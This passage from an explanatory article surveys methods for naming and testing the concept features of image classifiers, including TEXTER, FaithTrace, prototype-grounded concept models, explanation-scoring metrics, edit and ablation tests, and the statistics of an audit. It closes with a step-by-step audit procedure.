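2. A technique called Integrated Gradients estimates how much each entry contributed to the score of the predicted class. It raises **z** from zero to its actual value in 100 steps, averages the gradient of the class score over the steps, and multiplies the average for each entry by the entry's value. TEXTER keeps the six entries with the highest results.
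3. An optimiser creates a "concept image" that activates those six entries as strongly as possible, while keeping some of the statistics of natural images.
4. The classifier processes the concept image, and a linear map converts the resulting features into CLIP's space.
5. TEXTER returns the closest phrases from a list of 130. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the class name, and the captioner Qwen2.5-VL writes the other 30 after receiving the photograph.

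The second step removes an active but unimportant feature. If the class score is a weighted sum of the entries, a cushion feature with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.5. A whisker feature with an activation of only 2 but a weight of 1.5 contributes 3, six times as much.

For the method to work, the concept image must preserve what led to the prediction. Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the classifier gave the concept image the same label as the original photograph. For a standard vision transformer, the labels matched 99% of the time with the SAE but only 11% without it. The SAE lowered the figure from 92% to 83% for the convolutional network ResNet-50, and from 79% to 48% for a version of ResNet-50 trained with the DINO method. Some concept images therefore do a poor job of preserving what led to the prediction.

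The main comparison used CLIP similarity to measure how well each method's phrases matched the concept images. On ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.227, Text-To-Concept 0.207 and randomly chosen phrases 0.205. Across five classifiers, TEXTER's lead over Text-To-Concept ranged from 0.007 to 0.020. But TEXTER chooses its phrases to match these same concept images, which gave it an advantage. An appendix to the 2025 preprint of the paper reports the same comparison with the original photographs, and there Text-To-Concept did better on all five classifiers. Text-To-Concept, the older method, is therefore the better captioner, but this doesn't show whether either method explains the classifier's decision.

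The same appendix describes a less circular test. An image-segmentation model located the region that each phrase refers to, and the researchers added these regions to a blank image or deleted them from the photograph. With TEXTER's phrases, the class score was 0.009 to 0.052 higher than with Text-To-Concept's when they added regions, and 0.022 to 0.050 lower when they deleted them, which are small but consistent improvements. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish between phrases that cover the same pixels, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

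None of these results shows that "cushions" was wrong for the cat. Many cats are photographed on sofas, so a classifier could have learned to use the cushions as a shortcut. "Whisker spots" sounds more plausible to a person, but that isn't evidence that the classifier uses them.

The concept image can also fail to show what the classifier responded to in the photograph. When a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER's explanation included "slender antennae". The researchers infer that the classifier misread twigs as an insect's limbs. But an image built to activate features for "stick insect" will tend to resemble a stick insect, whatever in the photograph activated those features.

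### Ranking phrases by their influence on the class score

The same three researchers found further faults in TEXTER's output. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, both TEXTER and Text-To-Concept gave explanations such as "birdseed" because there were seeds on the ground. Their paper *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (May 2026) introduces FaithTrace, which ranks phrases by their effect on the class score. For the brambling, it gave the explanation "orange mottled plumage".

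FaithTrace uses the same linear map into CLIP's space. For each phrase *t*, it finds the direction in which the classifier's feature vector **z** would have to move to become more similar to the phrase, and scales that direction to length 1. Call the result **v**ₜ. The influence of the phrase on class *c* is the directional derivative

∇g_c(**z**) · **v**ₜ

where g_c is the class score and ∇g_c(**z**) is its gradient, which lists how fast the score rises with each feature. The directional derivative is therefore the rate at which the class score changes as the features start to move towards the phrase.

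Take a classifier with only two features and a score for "gull" that has the gradient (3, −1). Suppose the phrases have these directions:

| Phrase | Direction | Influence on "gull" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "open sea" | (0.6, −0.8) | 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6 |
| "black-tipped tail" | (0.8, 0.6) | 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| "perched on a branch" | (0, 1) | −1 |

A step of length 0.1 towards "open sea" would raise the score by about 0.26, and the same step towards "black-tipped tail" would raise it by 0.18. FaithTrace would rank "open sea" first, even if the tail is more obvious in the photograph. The phrase about the branch has a negative influence, so moving towards it would lower the score.

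Yamauchi and colleagues counted how often each method's first choice had a negative influence, meaning that it pointed away from the class it was supposed to explain. The results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in percent, were:

| Classifier | Random phrase | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER | FaithTrace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 83.0 | 43.8 | 30.9 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 39.0 | 25.4 | 3.6 |
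| DINO ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 35.4 | 29.9 | 2.3 |
| ViT | 62.1 | 42.1 | 27.4 | 0.7 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 78.7 | 48.7 | 62.5 | 4.2 |

FaithTrace was certain to do best because it picks the phrase with the highest influence, and it failed only when all 130 phrases had a negative influence. The comparison between the other methods is more informative. TEXTER did better than Text-To-Concept on four classifiers and worse on the fifth, where most of TEXTER's explanations had a negative influence.

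Random phrases did surprisingly badly, given that the language models wrote them to suit the predicted class. This may be because moving the features towards any text vector also moves them away from the photograph's own vector, which already fits the class. If so, a negative influence would not prove that the classifier treats the cue as evidence against the class.

A high influence doesn't prove that the cue contributed to the original prediction either. It measures what would happen if the features moved towards the phrase, so "open sea" could rank first for a gull photographed in a car park. If the classifier's last layer is linear, as in an ordinary ResNet, the gradient for a class is the same for every photograph, so the photograph affects the ranking only through the directions of the phrases. TEXTER's Integrated Gradients step accounts for how active each feature was, but the method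 loses precision when it turns the features into a picture and then into words.

FaithTrace is useful to an auditor because it can name a background, such as "glass aquarium" for one goldfish. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, Text-To-Concept's explanation was "bird in motion", while FaithTrace's was "wetland habitat". Most of the training photographs of that heron show wetlands, so the background is a plausible cause of the mistake. However, the researchers changed the classifier's internal features, not the photograph. Replacing the background behind the jay would test this more directly.

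### Keeping pictures attached to the names

All these methods describe a feature in words without keeping images to show what the words refer to. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a concept bottleneck that keeps visual prototypes attached to every named concept. A person can look up which pictures the model treats as "has stripes" and correct them.

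A Prototype-Grounded Concept Model (PGCM) first divides a photograph into parts, such as a face's hair, skin, nose and lips, and masks everything else. It compares each part with a set of learned prototypes and turns the similarities into weights *q*ⱼ that sum to 1. Each prototype *j* also has a probability πⱼ for every concept, and the part's probability for a concept is

Σⱼ *q*ⱼ πⱼ

Suppose a part matches two prototypes with weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their probabilities for "has stripes" are 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the model marks stripes as present. It passes only this yes or no to the class layer, which limits leakage.

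Halfway through training, Colamonaco and colleagues replace each prototype with the most similar real image part from the training set. From then on, the model computes the prototype's vector from that picture, so the prototype can't contain anything the picture lacks. The KL divergence used in training only pushes the model to spread its weights over several prototypes and is unrelated to whether the names are right.

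The finished model comes with a table that lists each prototype's picture and concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", "red" means "looks like the first picture or looks like the second". A reviewer who disagrees with an entry can change the prototype's concepts, delete the prototype or add a new one.

To test such corrections, the researchers trained a PGCM on pairs of coloured handwritten digits after relabelling 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s, which left some prototypes with the wrong digit label. Deleting those prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A summary of captions tends to preserve errors like these, which follow a consistent pattern.

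With clean labels, the model was about as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck on digits and birds. On faces it was slightly less accurate, with 78.5% against 81.3% for concepts and 83.0% against 84.0% for classes.

Colamonaco and colleagues leave the checking to people and demonstrate it with sample rows from the tables, but they did not measure how often reviewers spot a wrong entry. A misplaced digit is obvious, but it takes an expert to notice that a bird's "rufous" wing is red. There is also more to check as the number of prototypes grows, from 30 for the digits to 350 for the birds. If the bird model used the common list of 112 concepts, its table would have 39,200 entries.

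The pictures also have some of the ambiguity that Nauta and colleagues found in ProtoPNet's prototypes. If every prototype for "has stripes" shows an orange animal, the reviewer may suspect that the model relies on colour but can't confirm it from the table.

Masking prevents a part's concepts from drawing directly on pixels elsewhere in the photograph. For the birds, the researchers skipped masking and treated the whole photograph as one part. The model can then match a photograph of a gull to a prototype because both show the sea, and the reviewer has to notice that the background is included. A PGCM is also a new classifier trained on labelled concepts, so an auditor can't use its table to find out what an existing classifier uses.

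## How can an auditor test a concept description before relying on it?

Suppose an auditor reads that a classifier recognises a species of gull by its "black-tipped tail". Before relying on this, the auditor needs to know whether a black tail tip activates the feature and whether the feature affects the decision. The common tests answer different parts of this question:

| Test | Caption accuracy | Faithfulness |
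| --- | --- | --- |
| People compare the description with the patches | Yes | No |
| A reader of the description predicts which new images activate the feature | Indirectly | Partly, because a concept that usually accompanies the right one can also score well |
| The auditor adds the concept to an image, or removes it, and measures the feature | No | Yes, for what activates the feature |
| The auditor changes the feature and measures the decision | No | No, because the result is the same whatever the feature's name |
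| People predict the classifier's output from the description | No | Only indirectly, because they can be right for other reasons |

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, surveyed tests of descriptions of language model features. They list ten studies in which a model had to predict a feature's activations from its description, but only three that changed the feature and observed the effect. They call for more tests of cause and effect.

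### Predicting which images activate the feature

An auditor can test a description by having a person or a model read it and mark which new images contain the concept, then comparing those marks with the feature's activations. Meissen and colleagues used one such test, Semantic Label Quality, to compare captioning choices.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 of the many ways to score the comparison. They altered the correct labels for a feature's concept in two ways. They doubled the number of images labelled "present" by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. Separately, they removed half of the "present" labels at random, to imitate one that is too narrow. A good score should fall in both cases.

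An invented example shows why some scores hardly change. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs, and these are exactly the gulls with black-tipped tails. "Gull" fits those 100 photographs and 100 others, while "flying gull with a black-tipped tail" fits only 50 of them. The scores, in percent, are:

| Score | Right description | Too broad | Too narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
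| Recall | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Precision | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 100 | 99 | 99.5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 100 | 99.5 | 75 |
| F1 | 100 | 67 | 67 |

Accuracy hardly falls because 9,800 of the photographs show no gull and don't activate the feature, so every description is right about them. Balanced accuracy averages the share of active images and the share of inactive images that the description gets right. It hardly falls for "gull" either, because that description is wrong about only 100 of the 9,900 inactive images. Both problems get worse as features become rarer, and SAE features are designed to be rare.

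Oikarinen and colleagues repeated this with real features from vision and language models. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of features in each test:

- Recall, balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC often failed to fall when the description was too broad. Recall never fell.
- Precision often failed to fall when the description was too narrow. So did the difference in average activation between images with and without the concept.
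- Accuracy and Spearman's rank correlation failed both tests.
- F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision–recall curve, and intersection over union (the overlap between the active images and the images that fit the description) passed both.

Recall doesn't show whether a description is too broad. This matters most for audits, because people usually check a description against the images that activate the feature most, which measures recall alone. "Bird" would pass that check for almost every prototype in a bird classifier.

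The choice of images also matters. Pearson correlation passed when the images were a random sample, but not when half of them came from the feature's strongest activations. With the second set, the correlation fell for only 60% of features when the description was too broad.

F1 can fail in the same way. If the test uses 100 active photographs and only 100 of the 9,900 inactive ones, about one of the sampled inactive photographs will show a gull, and "gull" will get an F1 of 99.5% instead of 67%. Semantic Label Quality uses a balanced sample, so it does little to penalise broad descriptions.

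Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also used features whose meaning they already knew, such as the output for a class, to measure how consistently each score ranked right descriptions above wrong ones. Pearson correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81 and recall 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

Like Semantic Label Quality, even the best of these scores can't distinguish between two concepts that always occur together in the test images. The auditor must find or make photographs that show one without the other.

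### Rating descriptions across the whole range of activations

Calculating the correlation exactly requires someone to label every image for every concept. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; later renamed *Beyond Top Activations*) estimates that this would cost about $600 for one feature and one description, with three paid raters per image. The paper's method reduces the cost to $0.72.

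The first way to reduce the number of labels needed is to change how the images are chosen. A random sample of 90 photographs will often contain no example of a rare concept. The researchers therefore drew images more often if the feature's activation was unusual and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, gave the concept an unusual score. They then corrected for the uneven sampling, so an image that was 20 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counted one-twentieth as much. Samples that mix top and random images usually lack this correction. The method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling.

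The second saving comes from handling raters' mistakes. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". If 10 of 1,000 photographs show a lizard, a rater with that error rate will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others, so most of the "yes" answers will be wrong.

The researchers therefore combined the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. If the prior is 1% and two raters say "yes", Bayes' rule gives

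0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

The concept is still more likely to be absent than present. If SigLIP's estimate gives a prior of 50%, the same two answers raise the probability to 98%. Using SigLIP's estimates this way cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. However, SigLIP's mistakes can now affect the result, which an auditor may not want if a similar model was used to help write the descriptions.

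The study compared five naming methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Testing the 1,000 neuron–description pairs cost $720, instead of an estimated $108,000. Linear Explanations, which picks a concept to fit the whole range of activations, had the highest average correlation at 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, which use language models to write descriptions, both scored about 0.12.

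Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the language-model methods did poorly because they describe only the strongest activations, which makes the descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. But Linear Explanations chose its concepts with SigLIP, which the evaluation also used, so the evaluation may have favoured it. It still came first when the researchers gave every image the same prior, though SigLIP had helped to select the images.

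The researchers also expect methods based on language models to do better on SAE features, which are more likely to represent a single concept. An auditor of a medical classifier would need expert raters, because it won't help to collect more ratings from people who can't recognise a blue-white veil.

### Scores that owe nothing to the description

A description can also get a high score because the test is too easy. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this in public test data for SAE features of language models. In one common test, a language model receives a description and several passages with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the description.

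The program that prepared the passages marked more words in passages where the feature was inactive, an average of 3.6 against 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks had a balanced accuracy of 96.9% on 500 GPT-2 features, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the descriptions. The rule required knowing how many marks the inactive passages contained, but a version without that information still reached 90.2% on 500 new features, against 84.4% for the language models.

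The language models weren't necessarily counting marks. When Chen gave active and inactive passages the same pattern of marks, the counting rule dropped to chance, but the score of the one original model that was rerun hardly changed. Chen also found no proof that earlier rankings of features or methods were wrong. But a score of 84% seems like stronger evidence for the descriptions than it is, because a rule that ignores them can score higher.

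Tests on images could have similar flaws. If only the active images have a highlighted region, a model can pick them out by the highlight. Batra and colleagues used heatmaps both to write descriptions and to check them, and the heatmaps may also have made the check easier.

Chen recommends reporting, beside every score, the best result from rules that ignore the description. Chen also requires that the score fall to that level or below when the descriptions are shuffled. In one test of predicted activations, the average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An auditor of an image classifier can swap descriptions in the same way, for example by testing the "black-tipped tail" feature with the description "red feet". If the score barely changes, the test isn't measuring the description.

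A second control is to describe the features of an untrained network. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations for neural networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found "activity" related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should test an explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

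An auditor could run the whole captioning process on a copy of the classifier with random weights. Some descriptions may still be correct, since even a random network can respond to colour. But if the descriptions are as convincing and score as well as the trained classifier's, the scores are not evidence of what the classifier learned.

### Adding or removing the concept

An edited photograph can separate concepts that usually occur together. Suppose three features all have the name "black-tipped tail", and their strongest images all show black-tailed gulls at sea. The auditor takes one such photograph, recolours the tail tip, replaces the background, and measures the features in all four combinations. The activations below are invented:

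| Feature | Black tip, sea | Black tip, land | White tip, sea | White tip, land |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Only feature A's name is accurate. Feature B responds to the sea, and feature C responds only when both the black tip and the sea are present. The test should use several photographs, because one bird may be unusual. It should also include a control edit, such as recolouring a similar area of the wing, to check whether the feature responds to any retouching.

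Generating new pictures of the concept is easier than editing photographs, but it tests less. Even if every generated picture of a flying gull with a black-tipped tail activates the feature, the feature may also respond to standing gulls. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated images favour descriptions that are too narrow, because the labels come from the prompts. A picture that shows the concept is counted as lacking it if its prompt didn't mention it. This weakens the main evidence for LINE, which also came from generated pictures.

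Someone must also check that each picture shows what it should. CLIP and multimodal models can be unreliable for this. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, found that they often score a typical picture higher than a correct one. Their benchmark, ProtoBias, pairs a correct but unusual image with a typical one that gets a detail wrong. One prompt describes an animal by a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat and branches that don't match the prompt.

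The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge preferred the correct image:

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 51 | 54 |
| VQAScore | 51 | 47 | 55 |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 28 | 32 |

CLIPScore measures the CLIP similarity between an image and a prompt, and VQAScore uses a model that answers questions about the image. CLIPScore did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures, which may have lowered GPT-5's result, and newer models may do better. The pairs were also designed to be difficult, so these results are not error rates for ordinary images.

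Edited photographs can be difficult for CLIP in the same way, however. A gull whose black tail tip has been recoloured still looks like a typical gull otherwise, so CLIP might match it to "black-tipped tail". A person should check the few edited pictures that an audit depends on.

### Strengthening a prototype and captioning the change

Researchers can also change the feature and look at the resulting picture, as Gu and colleagues did for a bird's tail. In *Patronus*, Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli did this with an image generator guided by prototype scores. They raised one prototype's score, generated the changed image, and had the captioning model BLIP describe both it and the original. They then counted which words became more common in the captions after the change.

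To test one prototype that seemed to represent curly hair, BLIP captioned 672 pairs of face images, each pair showing a face before and after a change. "Curly" appeared 409 more times in the captions of the changed images, "hair" 307 more times and "long" 66 more times. This is better evidence than a caption of the prototype's patch, because anything BLIP mentions equally often before and after the change cancels out.

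The method fails when the captioner has no suitable words. One prototype added heavy eye make-up, but the words that increased were all related to gender. The captioner, BLIP, had apparently responded to the make-up without naming it. An auditor who read only the words would conclude that the prototype represented gender, so the words need to be accompanied by the changed pictures, which show the make-up.

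An auditor can also use the pictures to find effects that a short name leaves out. When Weng and colleagues strengthened prototypes for black hair, the people in their example images stopped smiling. The generator had learned a correlation in its training photographs, so "black hair" would be an accurate but incomplete description.

Weng and colleagues also checked whether the change affected the intended prototype. When they measured the scores again in the generated images, the chosen prototype's score had risen by about 0.35 on average, while the others had hardly changed. This check involves no words, so it tests control over the prototype but not whether the prototype's name is accurate.

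They left some prototypes without a description because they could find no clear meaning in them, and they argue that language can't fully express visual information. They add that text can omit visible things, such as medical devices that radiology reports don't mention. The captioning test therefore can't show that a prototype is meaningless. If no word becomes more common, the prototype may still represent something the captioner can't name.

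Patronus generates images and doesn't classify them. To use this test on a classifier, an auditor would need a separate image generator. Meissen and colleagues trained one, but its pictures did not always match the intended features.

### Changing the feature and watching the decision

Once the auditor knows what activates a feature, they can test whether the classifier uses it by setting the feature to zero, running the rest of the classifier and comparing the class scores with the original ones.

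Suppose feature A has an activation of 5.0 and a weight of 0.4 for "gull" in a linear final layer. Setting the activation to zero lowers the gull score by 5.0 × 0.4 = 2.0. If gull was ahead of the next class by 1.5, the prediction changes. This shows that the decision depends on the feature. It doesn't show that the feature's name is accurate, because the score would fall by the same amount whatever the feature was called.

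The auditor has to use the photograph to test whether the named concept affects the decision. Recolouring the tail tip lowered feature A from 5.0 to 0.6, so the change in this feature should lower the gull score by 4.4 × 0.4 = 1.76. If the edited photograph's score falls by about that much, the auditor has good evidence that the classifier uses the black tip in this picture.

Removing a feature and editing the image can give different results. A classifier may have several features for the black tip, so removing one may not change the prediction even if the tip is important, whereas recolouring the tip would affect all of them. An edit may also lower the score through an unrelated feature that responds to the retouched pixels, which is another reason to use a control edit.

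An auditor should include photographs that the classifier gets wrong in the test. A feature that responds to the sea may have little effect on how the classifier labels a typical gull, which it could recognise by the head and beak. But the same feature may cause it to mistake a tern over water for a gull.

### Asking people to predict the output

Descriptions are meant to help people understand a classifier, so researchers sometimes test whether the descriptions help people predict its answers. In June 2026, Martí-Pérez, Bontveit and colleagues did this in *LLMs as Verbal Translation Layer for TSC Explanations* for classifiers of time series, which are measurements over time drawn as curves. GPT-5.1 received three example curves for each class and wrote short rules, for example that one class stays close to zero in the early region.

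Twenty technically trained people then predicted the classifier's answers for new curves. Each person worked on two datasets, with only the example curves for one and with the curves and rules for the other. The results were:

| Dataset | Correct, curves only | Correct, with rules | Confidence, curves only | Confidence, with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECG200 (harder) | 77.0% | 79.3% | 2.7 of 5 | 4.1 of 5 |
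| Chinatown (easier) | 79.8% | 93.0% | Lower | Higher |

The rules helped a great deal on Chinatown, where the classes differ clearly in one region. On ECG200, they made participants much more confident but hardly more accurate. The ECG200 rules referred to several regions and used vague terms such as "often" and "tends to", which participants found hard to apply to borderline curves.

The study was small, and the researchers chose the best of three sets of rules by testing how well GPT-5.1 could apply them. The confidence result is still a warning for auditors. Martí-Pérez and colleagues point out that an explanation that raises confidence more than accuracy could be harmful where the stakes are high. Asking auditors whether they find a description helpful would not show whether it has this effect.

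The test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The classifier labelled about 98% of the Chinatown curves correctly, so a rule that described the true classes would predict the classifier's answers almost perfectly, whatever the classifier relied on. Similarly, anyone who can recognise a gull can predict the output of a good gull classifier without reading its explanation.

A better test would use pictures for which rival descriptions imply different answers. If one description says that the classifier uses the tail and another says that it uses the sea, an auditor could ask people who have read one or the other to predict the classifier's answer for a black-tailed gull in a car park. Their predictions would depend on which description they had read, and the classifier's answer would show which description was more useful.

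### An audit in numbers

All of these tests take too much work to run by hand on thousands of features, so auditors will probably use captions to choose which features to test. Suppose a classifier has 300 prototypes, 20 of which encode shortcuts. The captions reveal 60% of the shortcuts, for instance by mentioning the sea, and wrongly suggest a shortcut for 5% of the other prototypes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
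| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No shortcut | 14 | 266 | 280 |
| Total | 26 | 274 | 300 |

The auditor sees 26 flags, 12 of which mark real shortcuts. Editing photographs for those 26 prototypes would find most of the shortcuts with less than a tenth of the work of testing all 300. But the other 8 shortcuts have harmless names, so the auditor can't tell them from the 266 unflagged prototypes without shortcuts by reading the descriptions.

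The share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the classifier's prototypes encode shortcuts, as well as on the captions. If only 2 of the 300 prototypes encoded shortcuts, the same captions would produce about 16 flags, of which only one would be correct on average.

To find out how many shortcuts the captions missed, the auditor can test a random sample of the unflagged prototypes. Suppose the auditor tests 60 and finds no errors. If 5% of the unflagged prototypes had wrong descriptions, the chance of such a clean result would be

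0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If an auditor finds no errors in 60 checks, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of checks when there are no errors. One error among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

Random checks can show that errors are uncommon, but they can't rule out one dangerous shortcut. A limit of 5% still allows for about 13 wrong descriptions among 274. In this example, a random sample of 60 has about a 13% chance of missing all 8 hidden shortcuts. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 checks by the rule of thumb, which is more than there are unflagged prototypes.

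The calculation also assumes that each check is reliable. A second captioner might make the same mistakes as the first, so the auditor needs edited photographs or another test that doesn't depend on captions.

An auditor won't know in advance what share of a classifier's shortcuts the captions reveal, but could estimate it by training copies of the classifier on images with known shortcuts, such as the printed class numbers that Alukaev and colleagues used. If the captions revealed 12 of 20 planted shortcuts, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Planted shortcuts may also be easier to describe than natural ones, so this estimate could be too high.

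### A procedure for the audit

Researchers who audit language models also have to decide how far to trust a model's descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. This training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and when they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they confirmed their findings with independent methods. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that tools that translate a model's activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

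An auditor of an image classifier can use descriptions in a similar way:

1. **Keep the patches and the raw captions.** Store the images that the captioner received, including any highlights, together with the request and the full reply. Add some images with weaker activations. Prototype-Grounded Concept Models keep pictures attached to their concepts by design, but with other methods the auditor has to ask for them. Without the pictures, nobody could have discovered that the "gender" words in Patronus came from eye make-up.

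2. **Record what the refinement removed.** List the rejected phrases with their scores and the reasons for rejecting them, and note which descriptions were merged. A filter that prefers sensible concepts may have deleted the shortcuts. The auditor should read the rejected phrases before the final list and treat any that mention backgrounds, borders or printed marks as flags.

3. **Test the descriptions that the verdict depends on.** Start with the flagged prototypes and those that most affect the decisions, especially the mistakes. Change the concept in real photographs, measure the feature and the class score, and compare the result with a control edit. Then test a random sample of the remaining descriptions to estimate how many are wrong. If a verdict says that a melanoma classifier uses the border of a lesion and ignores the skin around it, both halves need a test.

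4. **Report untested descriptions as hypotheses.** For each description, state which test it passed, on how many images, and how a shuffled description scored on the same test. "Feature 212 responds to black tail tips in 18 of 20 edited photographs" is a finding. "Feature 212: black-tipped tail", with only a caption behind it, is a guess about what to test next.
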